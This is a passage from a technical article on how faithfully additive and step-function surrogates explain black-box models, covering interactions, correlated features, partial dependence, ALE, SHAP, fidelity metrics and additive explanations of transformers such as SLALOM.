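| 2.3 | 0.963 | 7 |
| 7.3 | 0.981 | 22 |
| 14.3 | 0.991 | 43 |

The first split produces nearly all of the gain, because the error follows the same 1/m² rule as coarse steps. With m equal regions along x₃, the error from this interaction falls to 1/m² of its original size, so two regions reduce the missing 15% to 3.75%. That predicts an R² of 0.9625, very close to the measured 0.963. Going from two regions to 14 raises R² by less than 3 percentage points and multiplies the number of plots by six.

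This approach works far better when interactions are abrupt. In a second test function, the slope of x₂ was −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on a yes-or-no feature and on whether x₁ was above its average. The additive share of this function is only 0.18, but four regions describe it exactly. In the setting Herbinger and colleagues examined most closely, SLIM and an algorithm called GUIDE found four regions in all 100 repetitions. The other two algorithms, MOB and CTree, tended to split on x₂ itself and needed many more regions.

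The regions can also change from one sample to the next. At SLIM's middle setting, different samples from the same smooth function gave between 2 and 14 regions, so two analysts with different samples could show the lender quite different sets of plots. For smooth interactions between continuous features, Herbinger and colleagues recommend at least considering a global model with pair terms instead.

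*GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) also fits linear models in rectangular regions, but it queries the black box at points spread evenly over the whole feature space. It keeps splitting a region until the region's linear model has an R² above 0.95 or too few points remain. On two simulated functions that were linear within rectangles, the average R² within the regions was 1 and 0.98. The paper reports no fidelity figures for real data, but it does check whether the features with the largest coefficients in a region were also the ones that changed the black box's output most there. For a neural network, the rank correlation was 0.77 on wine data, 0.01 on Parkinson's disease data and −0.19 on house prices. Visani and colleagues attribute the decline to the larger number of features in the last two datasets. Evenly spread points become sparser as features are added, which leaves too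 few in each region to follow a complicated function.

### Interactions and provable explanations

Interactions also make it harder to prove anything about a model. A sufficient explanation of a classification is a set of features whose values guarantee the class, however the remaining features vary, and the smallest such set is the most useful. In the lender's step-function surrogate, an applicant with an income of 80,000 dollars and a debt ratio of 10% has log-odds of 0.9 + 1.3 + 0.8 = 3.0. If income can take any value, the log-odds fall by at most 2.5, to 0.5, and the surrogate still approves the applicant, so the debt ratio alone is a sufficient explanation. Income alone is also sufficient, because varying the debt ratio also lowers the log-odds by at most 2.5. Varying both could lower them by 5.0, to −2.0, and change the decision.

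Finding the smallest set is easy in an additive model. We compute the largest possible drop for each feature separately, then release the features in order from smallest drop to largest, until the next one would use up the margin. Bassan and colleagues showed that this also works for neural additive models, in which each one-feature function is a neural network. The number of queries to a verification program grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

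Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that when such models contain interactions, adding each term's largest drop no longer reliably gives the largest drop in the score. In one of their examples, changing x₂ lowers one pair term from 3 to −2 and raises another from −2 to 3, so the score stays at 1. Adding the worst value of each term would give −4 and wrongly suggest that the class could change. They prove that for some fixed number of features per interaction, finding the smallest sufficient explanation is as hard as it is for neural networks in general. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, the number of verification queries then grows exponentially in the worst case. The theorem doesn't show that pairs are enough to cause this.

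The difficulty comes from interactions that overlap. If x₁ interacts only with x₂, and x₃ only with x₄, we can treat each pair as a single unit and add up the worst drops again. Refaeli and colleagues show that the number of queries is again linear if every group of connected features is small. On nine datasets, they compared their method with two simpler ones that remove features one at a time. On HELOC, a credit dataset, the smallest explanations contained 21% of the features on average, against 55% and 62% for the simpler methods. They took about 12 minutes to compute, while the simpler methods took 50 or more. On California housing data, which have few features, the simpler methods were faster.

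Their other solution is to require a stronger guarantee, which lets x₂ take a different value in each term where it appears. The drops then add up again, and any explanation that passes this stricter test is also sufficient in the ordinary sense. But the test can reject a sufficient set, as in the example with x₂, so the explanations may be longer than necessary.

If an analyst adds pair tables to a step-function surrogate, choosing a few pairs that share no features therefore makes the surrogate easier to compute with as well as easier to read. The resulting guarantee still covers only the surrogate. If the surrogate fails to explain 10% of the variance in the black box's scores, the black box may reject an applicant whom the surrogate provably approves.

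## Correlated features and measured fidelity

Partial dependence gives the best additive fit if the features are independent, but in tabular data they seldom are. For example, applicants with high incomes tend to have low debt ratios. "The effect of income" can then mean either the change in an applicant's score when we change only their income, or the difference in score between people who earn a lot and people who don't. The two are the same when the features are independent.

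For the ten applicants in the joint-fit example, the estimated contribution of a high income varies widely by method. It is 1.2 with partial dependence and 1.75 with the joint fit. Subtracting the average score of the other seven applicants (0) from that of the three high earners (who scored 4, 4 and 0) gives 2.67. Part of that difference comes from low debts, which two of the three high earners also have. Adding up such averages for both features counts the overlap twice and lowers R² to 0.56, compared with 0.69 for the partial dependence curves and 0.77 for the joint fit.

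### Four curves for the same feature

The simple average over real cases is the conditional curve of a feature. Writing E for an average over the population,

Cⱼ(v) = E[f(x) for cases with xⱼ = v]

The conditional curve needs no artificial cases, but it includes the effects of correlated features. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) gives an example with a linear score, β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, and two standard normal features with correlation ρ. The conditional curve of the first feature is (β₁ + β₂ρ)x₁. If β₁ is zero, the black box does not use the first feature, but the curve still has a slope of β₂ρ.

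Partial dependence avoids this mistake because it overwrites one feature and leaves the others unchanged. In the linear example, its slope is exactly β₁. However, it relies on the black box's predictions for combinations of feature values that hardly occur. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, simulated 200 cases close to the line x₂ = x₁, with the outcome x₁ + x₂², and fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves. For x₁ near 0.2, partial dependence also averages the tree's predictions for cases with a large x₂. The data contain no such cases, and the tree's predictions for them were far too high, which made the curve too high as well. In 50 repetitions with neural networks and noisy outcomes, many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be of much use.

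Apley judges the curves against the formula that generated the data. The partial dependence curve does describe the tree correctly, since the tree gives those predictions in the empty corner. But readers of the plot usually want to know how the model treats cases that occur in practice, and this curve is partly an average over cases that never will.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) curves, which Apley proposes instead, use only small changes to real cases. To find the effect of raising the debt ratio from 30% to 40%, we take the applicants whose ratio already lies in that range, score each of them once at 30% and once at 40%, and average the differences. Doing this for every interval and adding up the averages from left to right gives the curve. With infinitely narrow intervals, this becomes

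ALEⱼ(v) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xⱼ for cases with xⱼ = z] dz − constant

where the integral runs from the lowest value of the feature up to v. An applicant with a debt ratio of 10% is never scored at 45%. And because each difference compares an applicant with a slightly altered copy of the same applicant, the other features cancel out. ALE therefore gives the right slope in the linear example, and in Apley's simulations its curves stayed close to the true ones.

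In practice, Apley places the interval boundaries at quantiles, so they depend on the data and not on the black box. The estimate has one value per interval, which makes it a step function. Computing it takes two black-box queries per row however many intervals there are, while partial dependence with 50 grid values takes 50 per row.

The fourth curve comes from SHAP, the best-known way of computing Shapley values for a model's predictions. For one case, let A(S) be the average score when the features in the set S have that case's values and all the others keep their observed values. We reveal the features one at a time and record how much A changes when feature j joins. Averaging this change over all possible orders gives feature j's Shapley value φⱼ. With two features,

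φ₁ = ½[A(1) − A(none)] + ½[A(1 and 2) − A(2)]

A Shapley value belongs to a single case, so a curve needs one more average:

SHAPⱼ(v) = E[φⱼ for cases with xⱼ = v]

If the black box is additive, partial dependence, ALE and SHAP all recover its terms, however correlated the features are, and only the conditional curve fails to. The choice among the first three therefore matters only when there are interactions, or when the model behaves as if there were interactions in regions without data.

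The usual advice, as in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), is to use partial dependence for independent inputs and ALE for correlated ones. Henckaerts and colleagues compared the two for their boosted trees on one insurance portfolio, where a vehicle's weight, value, top speed and horsepower are strongly correlated. The curves nearly coincided where there were many policyholders and were shifted up or down relative to each other where there were few. They kept partial dependence, reasoning that maidrr uses the curves only to group values and gives rare values little weight. That is sensible for boosted trees, but a neural network can behave much more erratically away from its training data.

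### The product of two correlated features

A simple interaction shows how correlation affects all four curves. Let the score be f = x₁x₂, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. The score has mean ρ and variance 1 + ρ².

Overwriting x₁ with v gives an average of v times the mean of x₂, which is zero. Both partial dependence curves are therefore flat, at every correlation. But if ρ is positive, the features usually have the same sign, and their product tends to be large whenever either of them is far from zero. Some of the score is therefore predictable from one feature at a time:

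- The conditional curve is the average of vx₂ when x₁ = v. Since x₂ then averages ρv, this is ρv², or ρ(v² − 1) after subtracting the mean.
- For ALE, the local slope in x₁ is x₂, which averages ρz at x₁ = z. Accumulating this up to v and centring the result gives ρ(v² − 1)/2. (Apley prints the curve without the ½, but the ½ follows from the definition.)
- For SHAP, A(none) is ρ, A(1) and A(2) are zero, and A(1 and 2) is x₁x₂, so φ₁ = (x₁x₂ − ρ)/2. The average at x₁ = v is again ρ(v² − 1)/2.

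The best additive fit must leave a remainder that averages zero at every value of each feature. Try the curve a(x² − 1) for both features. When x₁ = v, the second feature's curve averages aρ²(v² − 1), so the two curves together average a(1 + ρ²)(v² − 1). This has to match the conditional curve, ρ(v² − 1), which gives a = ρ/(1 + ρ²). The variance of the fitted sum is 4ρ²/(1 + ρ²), and dividing by the variance of the score gives

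R² = 4ρ²/(1 + ρ²)²

At ρ = 0.5 this is 64%.

| Correlation | Partial dependence | Conditional curves | ALE or SHAP curves | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

At a correlation of 0.9, each feature's conditional curve contains nearly the whole effect, so adding the curves counts it twice. ALE and SHAP give half of the effect to each feature and come very close to the best fit.

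Apley considers it unclear whether the flat curve or the quadratic one is the more meaningful main effect, and calls the debate largely academic, since with such a strong interaction one should look at both features together. The choice matters more for a surrogate meant to reproduce the black box's scores on real cases, because the quadratic curves do this much better. The flat curves, however, correctly show that raising x₁ alone has no effect on average across the population. To find the additive share of a black box with correlated features, an analyst needs a joint fit, because the sum of the partial dependence curves can have an R² well below that share, or even below zero.

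### Concurvity

Correlation also makes the result of a joint fit less certain. Suppose the lender's applicants who earn 60,000 dollars or more are exactly those with a debt ratio below 20%. The surrogate's plots give them +1.3 for income and +0.8 for debt, a total of 2.1. Levels of 0 and +2.1 would give every applicant the same score. So would +2.6 and −0.5, although the debt plot would then make very low debt look like a disadvantage. All three versions have the same fidelity on these applicants, whichever measure is used.

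This is an extreme case of concurvity. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) defines concurvity as occurring when some function of one feature is approximately a sum of functions of the others, hᵢ(xᵢ) ≈ Σ hⱼ(xⱼ). Collinearity is the special case in which the functions are straight lines. When the relation is only approximate, the best fit is unique, but a small change in the sample can move much of an effect from one plot to another. If two features with straight-line effects have a correlation of 0.9, the sampling variance of each fitted slope is about five times what it would be without the correlation (1/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3).

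*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) adds a penalty during training for correlation between the features' contributions. In a test with seven features and severe concurvity, models with this penalty found the three features on which the outcome directly depended. Models with an ordinary penalty on the size of the terms also found them, but did not reduce the concurvity. The correlation penalty should make plots more stable, but it carries a risk in a surrogate. The black box may use both of two correlated features, and a plot that gives one of them the whole effect would then be wrong with no visible loss of R².

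If no applicant has both a high income and heavy debts, there is no true label for that combination, but an analyst can still make up such an applicant and query the black box. Partial dependence does this, so it separates the effects of income and debt where a joint fit can't. The result depends on how the black box behaves where it had no data.

### Hooker's decomposition for dependent features

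In 2007, Giles Hooker extended functional ANOVA to dependent features. The score is still a sum of functions f_S, one for each set S of features, but each function now has to satisfy a weaker condition. For every smaller set T inside S and every function g of the features in T,

E[f_S · g] = 0

In the generalized decomposition, the interaction between income and debt, for instance, must be uncorrelated with every function of income alone and every function of debt alone. It may be correlated with functions of a third feature, which the classical decomposition does not allow. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces this condition to work by Stone in 1994 and credits Hooker with recasting it as a problem of minimising squared error under constraints. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) gives conditions under which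 the solution exists and is unique. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) shows that the solution reduces to the classical decomposition when the features are independent.

With two features, Hooker's main effects add up to the best additive fit, because the interaction is uncorrelated with every additive function. For the product, the main effects are the curves ρ/(1 + ρ²) · (x² − 1) found above.

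With three features this no longer holds. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently. The black box outputs x₁x₂ and ignores a third feature, x₃, which equals x₁x₂ in 90% of cases and −x₁x₂ in the rest. The best additive fit is 0.8x₃, with an R² of 0.64, so a joint fit gives a large step to the one feature the black box doesn't use and flat lines to the two it does. Hooker's main effects are all zero, as are the partial dependence curves. Their R² is 0, but they wouldn't lead an analyst to think that changing x₃ would change the score. No two of these features are correlated, so the analyst could not have spotted the problem in a table of correlations.

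When features depend on one another, an explanation can have high fidelity to the black box and still be wrong about which features matter. A joint fit of the step functions is better for predicting the black box's output on new cases from the same population, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what would happen if an applicant changed one feature.

Hooker's decomposition has been hard to compute, which is partly why Apley recommends ALE. Ferrere and colleagues make the computation much easier for continuous features on a bounded range. For each feature in S, they take a polynomial that integrates to zero over that feature's range. They then multiply these polynomials and divide the product by the joint density of the features in S. In the average E[f_S · g], the density cancels. The remaining integral is over at least one feature that g does not contain, and the polynomial for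 that feature makes the integral zero. Any combination of these functions therefore meets Hooker's condition, so ordinary least squares can find the coefficients.

Ferrere and colleagues tried this on neural networks and XGBoost models for six datasets. For five of the 12 models they used main effects only, which amounts to a joint additive fit, and reproduced between 86% and 94% of the variance in the outputs. The other seven models also needed effects for pairs of features, and with these included the method reproduced between 85% and 99%. The theory requires every combination of feature values to have some minimum density, so it does not cover the lender whose high earners all have low debts. The densities also have to be estimated, and Ferrere and colleagues do not analyse how errors in those estimates affect the curves.

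### Adding up the curves on real data

Selbæk and Hammer measured how much of a black box's output each kind of curve captures. They used 13 real datasets, eight for classification and five for regression, with 270 to 8,192 rows and 5 to 57 features. They also used nine synthetic designs in which they controlled the correlations and interactions. On every dataset, they trained a random forest, gradient-boosted trees, a neural network and a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and repeated everything on 20 random splits.

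In the main test, which involves no fitting, they drew the curves on the training data, added them up, set the overall level, and compared the sum with the black box's output on the remaining quarter of the rows. In a second version, they used least squares to scale each curve by its own factor. In a third, they shuffled the values along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but destroys their connection to the feature. The table gives averages for the real datasets and all four types of black box. The last column compares the unfitted sums with the true labels on the classification tasks.

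| Curves | R², plain sum | R², refitted | R², shuffled | AUC, plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 | 0.895 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 | 0.870 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 | 0.890 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 | 0.845 |

The plain SHAP sums beat partial dependence by 0.096 on average and on 12 of the 13 datasets. ALE and partial dependence did not differ significantly (p = 0.78), despite the usual advice to prefer ALE when features are correlated. Selbæk and Hammer suspect that staying near the data helps ALE and that interactions hurt it, but they did not test this.

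The order reversed on the five synthetic designs with independent features, where partial dependence beat SHAP every time, though only by 0.005 on average. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that dependence between features entirely explains the ranking. The product example supports them, since its SHAP curves capture the part of the interaction that correlation makes predictable and its partial dependence curves do not. But real datasets differ from synthetic ones in more than their correlations, so comparing SHAP with partial dependence on the correlated synthetic designs would have given stronger evidence. Selbæk and Hammer report only the effect of refitting on those designs.

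After refitting, SHAP's lead shrinks from 0.096 to 0.018, so about four fifths of it came from the heights of the curves and the rest from their shapes. A multiplier stretches every jump on a step function's plot but leaves the cut points where they are. An analyst can therefore take cut points from a partial dependence curve and recover much of the lost fidelity by fitting the heights to the black box's scores.

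LIME gains most from refitting. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to the ridge penalty, which shrinks LIME's slopes. That may be only part of the reason. Garreau and von Luxburg found the penalty almost harmless with 5,000 samples, though Selbæk and Hammer used only 1,000. Selbæk and Hammer also predicted each new case with a distance-weighted mixture of the LIME models for nearby cases. This gave an R² of only 0.463, so keeping the explanations local did not help.

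Selbæk and Hammer drew conditional curves of the black boxes' outputs, with the same binning, to test whether SHAP does well only because its curves average over real cases, as conditional curves do. After refitting, the conditional curves reached an R² of 0.781, below all the SHAP, ALE and partial dependence figures, though the difference from ALE could be due to chance (p = 0.08). For the tree models, R² differed by less than 0.001 between the version of SHAP that computes A(S) by overwriting features and the version that conditions on them.

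Measured against the labels, the SHAP sums came within 0.005 of the AUC of the additive model trained directly on the labels. Plain linear models reached 0.883, higher than the ALE and LIME sums. Selbæk and Hammer give no R² for an additive model fitted to the black boxes' outputs, so we can't tell how far 0.823 is from the best R² that one-feature curves could reach. In the comparison by Tan and colleagues, additive models whose curves were fitted jointly to the black box's outputs always had the lowest error.

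The averages probably overstate how well partial dependence performs. Selbæk and Hammer left out the magic_telescope dataset because the partial dependence sum for its support vector machine was so bad that it dominated every average. They acknowledge that this removes the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts. The dataset appears to be the same one, Magic, on which Tan and colleagues found partial dependence far worse than a joint fit.

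The results also carry over to step plots only roughly. Selbæk and Hammer mostly joined the points of their curves with straight lines rather than steps. Approximating a straight line with 20 steps, the number of bins they used for SHAP, would lose about 0.25% of its variance, while using four steps would lose about 6%. They ran LIME without bins, so their LIME figures don't measure the fidelity of its default bars. Their classification results are for probabilities, not log-odds.

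Selbæk and Hammer also found a problem in the reference software for LIME that affects anyone who runs it in regression mode to explain log-odds. The software stores two labeled copies of the coefficients with opposite signs, and the copy whose label seems the obvious choice reverses the sign of every effect. An analyst can catch this by first explaining a model whose output is known to rise with one feature.

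### What refitting reveals about dependence

With independent features, partial dependence curves need no multipliers, so any real gain from refitting is a sign that the features depend on each other. Selbæk and Hammer propose using this gain as a quick check for dependence, since it takes one extra least-squares fit and no estimate of the feature distribution. They tested it on the synthetic classification designs, and the table gives the gain as a percentage of the original R².

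| Correlation | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (five designs) | −0.1 to 0.3 | −4.1 to −1.5 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −0.4 to 0.1 |
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.60 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 18.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.85 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 59.0 | 38.0 |

The gain grows with the correlation, but by very different amounts for different models. At a correlation of 0.85, the plain sums still had an R² of about 0.9 for the two tree ensembles, compared with 0.54 for the neural network and 0.62 for the support vector machine. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but did not test, that this is because a tree ensemble can only output values it learned from real cases, whereas the other two models extrapolate freely when partial dependence evaluates them away from the data. The random forest's gain is negative even without correlation, so an analyst has to know what is normal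 for each type of model before interpreting a small gain.

A gain near zero also doesn't prove that the curves are good. For the product of two features, partial dependence is flat and no multiplier can improve it, so the gain is zero at every correlation, even when the best additive fit would explain 64% of the variance. An additive black box also shows no gain, however strongly its features are correlated, but in that case the curves are already right.

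Selbæk and Hammer write that leaving out the multipliers lowers R² by 1% to 2% at the correlations typical of tabular data. The loss seems much larger on their own real datasets, where refitting raised the average R² of partial dependence from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of 15%. They also report that 48% of the ALE, SHAP and LIME results on real data had a higher R² than the partial dependence sum, whose R² would have been the upper limit if the features had been independent.

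### Metrics that favour damaged explanations

Selbæk and Hammer tested five of the many other proposed measures of an explanation's quality alongside their own R². They damaged each explanation by adding noise to its curves or shuffling the values, then checked whether each measure rated the original higher. Noise of 0.5 means a standard deviation half that of the curve. The entries are the share of comparisons that the measure got right, where guessing would give 0.5.

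| Metric | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| R² against the black box | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of features with their averages and checks whether the score changes as the explanation implies. It did about as well as R². Infidelity applies small random changes to a case and compares the resulting change in score with the one the explanation predicts. It usually detected noise but rated the shuffled curves better in about two thirds of the comparisons. Selbæk and Hammer say this is because the test responds largely to the size of the effects, which shuffling preserves.

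Complexity and sparseness measure how far an explanation concentrates on a few features, and both usually gave the damaged version a better score at every level of damage. Noise tends to inflate one feature's contribution at random, which makes an explanation look more concentrated. Neither metric was meant to measure fidelity, so a high score on them is not a reliable sign of a good explanation. This mistake is easy to make with step plots because fewer features and fewer steps do make them easier to read.

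The test favours R² somewhat, as Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge, because they damaged the curves and R² is computed directly from them. Max-sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation when the case changes slightly, may also have scored well because of the type of damage, since noise and shuffling both make curves jagged. A set of flat plots would get a perfect max-sensitivity score even though it would explain nothing.

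## Deep networks with entangled inputs

An additive surrogate can describe a neural network well even when the network is deep. One-feature functions often suffice when the inputs are named quantities such as income or blood pressure, as they did for some of the networks that Tan and colleagues copied. People put such features in a table because each means something by itself.

If we shift a photograph of a cat ten pixels to the left, nearly every pixel changes, but the photograph still shows a cat. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the class from the brightness of any one pixel. The same is often true of any one coordinate of an embedding, the list of numbers a network uses to represent a word, a text or an image. Such inputs are entangled, meaning that they affect the score only in combination. Words are only partly entangled, since "terrible" usually counts against a film wherever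 it appears, while the effect of "not" depends on the next word.

### A simple score in the wrong coordinates

A score can be very simple and still look hopeless to an additive surrogate. Suppose a network has d inputs, all independent and standard normal, and its score is f = u², where

u = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d) / √d

The score depends on one number, u, which is also standard normal. A plot of the score against u would be a parabola, and a step function of u could follow it as closely as we like. But the surrogate only has the raw inputs. Multiplying out the square gives

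u² = (1/d) Σᵢ xᵢ² + (2/d) Σ_i<j xᵢxⱼ

The squares are functions of one input each. The products are pure interactions, because xᵢxⱼ averages zero for any fixed xᵢ. Each xᵢ² has a variance of 2, so the squares together contribute d × 2/d² = 2/d. The variance of u² is 2, and the additive share is therefore

(2/d) ÷ 2 = 1/d

An additive function of single inputs can explain at most 50% of the score's variance with two inputs, 10% with ten and 1% with 100. With 100 inputs, the partial dependence on any one of them rises from 0.99 at x = 0 to 1.03 at x = 2, while the score has a standard deviation of 1.41, so all 100 plots would look flat. Adding tables for a few pairs of inputs wouldn't help, because there are 4,950 pairs and each accounts for 0.02% of the variance.

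Mixing the inputs lowers the share this much only because the score falls and then rises as u increases. If the score were 3u, it would be a sum of one-input functions and the share would be 1. If the score were 1 for positive u and 0 otherwise, the share would be about 64% for large d, and a threshold on the sum of the inputs would reproduce every label.

Neighbouring pixels are also far from independent, and correlation changes the result a great deal. If every pair of inputs has correlation ρ, the best additive fit to u² has

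R² = [1 + (d − 1)ρ]² / (d · [1 + (d − 1)ρ²])

With 100 inputs, a correlation of just 0.1 between them raises the additive fit's R² from 1% to 60%. However, the fit's curves are 60 times as tall as the partial dependence curves, whose sum has an R² of only 2%. As with the product of two correlated features, the tall curves reflect the correlation. Changing one input alone still has almost no effect on average, so the 60% is not evidence that single pixels matter.

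### A repeated word and a proof about transformers

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove a stronger kind of mismatch for transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer takes a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An additive model of a text gives each token a weight, which may depend on its position, and adds up the weights to get the log-odds:

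F(t₁, …, t_n) = b + w₁(t₁) + … + w_n(t_n)

A transformer instead converts each token into a value vector and averages these vectors using attention weights. The softmax function ensures that these weights are positive and sum to one. In a single-layer transformer, the classifier reads the result at one position, so the log-odds depend only on the embedding of the token at that position and the weighted average of the value vectors.

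The proof uses a text that consists of one token, say "perfect", repeated k times.

1. Every copy has the same embedding and therefore the same value vector v.
2. Every copy also gets the same attention score, so softmax gives each a weight of 1/k.
3. The weighted average is k × (1/k) × v = v, whatever k is.
4. The token at the position that the classifier reads is always "perfect". Both things on which the log-odds depend are thus the same for one copy as for fifty, and so are the log-odds.
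5. In an additive model, the k-th copy adds w_k("perfect"). If the log-odds never change, this weight must be zero for every k from 2 upwards.

The argument works for any token, so the only additive models such a transformer can represent are constants and functions of the first token. Adding attention heads doesn't change this, because each head returns its own v regardless of k. Adding layers doesn't change it either, because a layer that receives identical vectors outputs identical vectors, which are the same for every length, so the argument applies to each layer in turn. It also applies to models such as GPT-2, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

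The theorem rests on three assumptions. The transformer has no positional embeddings, the vectors that real models add to mark each token's place in the text. Leemann and colleagues also treat the special opening token of BERT, a widely used text model, as an ordinary token. Finally, a single additive formula must be exactly right for texts of every length up to the maximum.

Leemann and colleagues argue that positional embeddings make no practical difference, because the layers after the attention step would have to undo the softmax for every possible text to produce a sum, and there are far more texts than those layers could memorise. This seems too strong, since the layers can undo the softmax without memorising texts. If a fixed opening token comes before n words and all get equal attention, the opening token's weight is 1/(n + 1). The later layers can work out the length from this weight,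 then multiply the average by n + 1 to get the sum. A transformer with an opening token could therefore come close to an additive model, but experiments would be needed to find out whether training leads to this.

### SLALOM

As an alternative surrogate, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM (softmax-linked additive log-odds model), which gives each token two scores. The value v(t) is the log-odds that the token produces on its own. The importance s(t) determines how much the token counts when others are present:

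F(t₁, …, t_n) = Σᵢ αᵢ v(tᵢ), with αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

Suppose "perfect" has a value of 2.5, "the" has a value of 0.5, and exp(s) is 4 for "perfect" and 1 for "the". The text "the perfect" then has log-odds of 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.1, whereas adding the two values would give 3.0. The text "perfect" has log-odds of 2.5, and repeating the word doesn't change them, as in the proof.

Transformers can represent any SLALOM exactly. If a black box is a SLALOM, an analyst can recover the scores of n tokens with 2n − 1 queries. Querying a token alone gives its value, and querying it with a reference token gives its importance. In the example, "the" and "perfect" together score 2.1, which is 80% of the way from 0.5 for "the" to 2.5 for "perfect", so "perfect" has four times the weight of "the". This method is numerically unstable on real networks, so Leemann and colleagues fit SLALOM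 by least squares to the scores of thousands of short or shortened texts.

SLALOM's score is a weighted average, which always lies between the lowest and highest of the values averaged, so if "not" and "bad" are both negative alone, SLALOM can't make "not bad" positive. It also gives the same words the same score in any order. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture the meaning of phrases.

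### How far trained transformers are from additive

Leemann and colleagues tested real architectures, with positional embeddings, on artificial reviews made from ten words. Each word had a true weight between −1.5 for "worst" and 1.5 for "perfect", and the reviews averaged 15 words. A review's true log-odds were the sum of its words' weights. After training, they gave the networks reviews containing only the word "perfect", for which the correct log-odds rise by 1.5 with every copy. Ordinary fully connected networks matched this increase fairly well, but BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 returned nearly constant values, and adding layers made no difference.

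One BERT model with four layers gave these log-odds:

| Review | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

The first two rows force an additive model to give "perfect" a weight of zero in second position. It must then predict −2.6 for "worst perfect", the same as for "worst" alone, but the actual value is 0.0. An additive model could fit the three two-word reviews exactly if it didn't also have to fit the one-word reviews, using weights of 1.25 for each "perfect" and −1.25 for each "worst". The contradiction arises only because the same weights have to cover both lengths.

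Long strings of "perfect" also hardly ever occur in the training data. For a fairer comparison, Leemann and colleagues fitted surrogates to the networks' log-odds on 10,000 new, ordinary reviews. The table gives the mean squared errors for the smallest and largest networks.

| Network | Layers | Linear model | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| BERT | 12 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| DistilBERT | 1 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
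| DistilBERT | 12 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

SLALOM has a lower error than the linear model every time, but the linear model's errors are small too. Given the word frequencies and weights in the experiment, a single word's weight has a variance of 0.373, so with an average of 15 words the true log-odds have a variance of about 5.6. If the networks' log-odds vary about as much, the linear model misses only 4% to 9% of their variance, and SLALOM 1% to 5%. The networks' outputs may well vary less than the true log-odds, in which case both models miss a larger share. An additive model with a separate weight for each position did worse than the linear model, even though the linear model is a special case of it. The likely reason is the lasso penalty in the fit.

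The theorem by Leemann and colleagues rules out an additive explanation that matches a transformer exactly across all text lengths. It doesn't show, as they conclude, that additive explanations can't have high fidelity for transformers. These experiments suggest that a plain sum of word weights can come close on typical texts, even though it fails completely on "perfect" repeated thirty times.

We can be more precise for the common case in which an analyst explains one text by deleting words from it. Suppose that the network behaves exactly like a SLALOM. If we delete a set of words whose attention weights add up to A, the log-odds change by

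ΔF = [Σ αᵢ (F − vᵢ)] / (1 − A)

where the sum runs over the deleted words. The numerator has one separate contribution per word, so the division by 1 − A is the only departure from additivity. Deleting words that had 5% of the attention changes the log-odds by about 5% more than the sum of their contributions. If they had half of it, the change is twice the sum. An additive explanation should thus work well for removing a few minor words from a long review, and badly for removing the most important words together or for very short texts.

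On real reviews, Leemann and colleagues deleted up to ten random tokens and used each explanation to predict the change in the classifier's score. SLALOM's mean squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the score back through the network's layers. LIME, SHAP and the other additive explanations had similar errors to one another, which Leemann and colleagues suggest may be about as low as any linear surrogate can get. The 70% reduction is relative, so it could mean a drop from 50% of the variance to 15%, or from 5% to 1.5%.

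The second score doesn't clearly help someone who only wants to know which words matter most. SLALOM and SHAP both averaged 0.032 on a standard test of how well explanations rank tokens, where lower is better. LIME averaged 0.094, almost entirely because of a poor result on GPT-2. The most faithful version of SLALOM took about 4 seconds per review, compared with nearly 12 for SHAP.

The networks in these tests were small, with two or six layers for the real reviews and at most 124 million parameters. Leemann and colleagues also applied SLALOM to BLOOM, a transformer with 7.1 billion parameters, but there they compared its scores with the words people had marked as important. SLALOM's values predicted those words with an AUC of 0.74. For Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention, the values reached 0.62 and the importances only 0.44, which is worse than guessing. Agreement with human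 readers doesn't measure fidelity to the network, since a network may use words that people would ignore.

### Lower bounds for single-feature contributions

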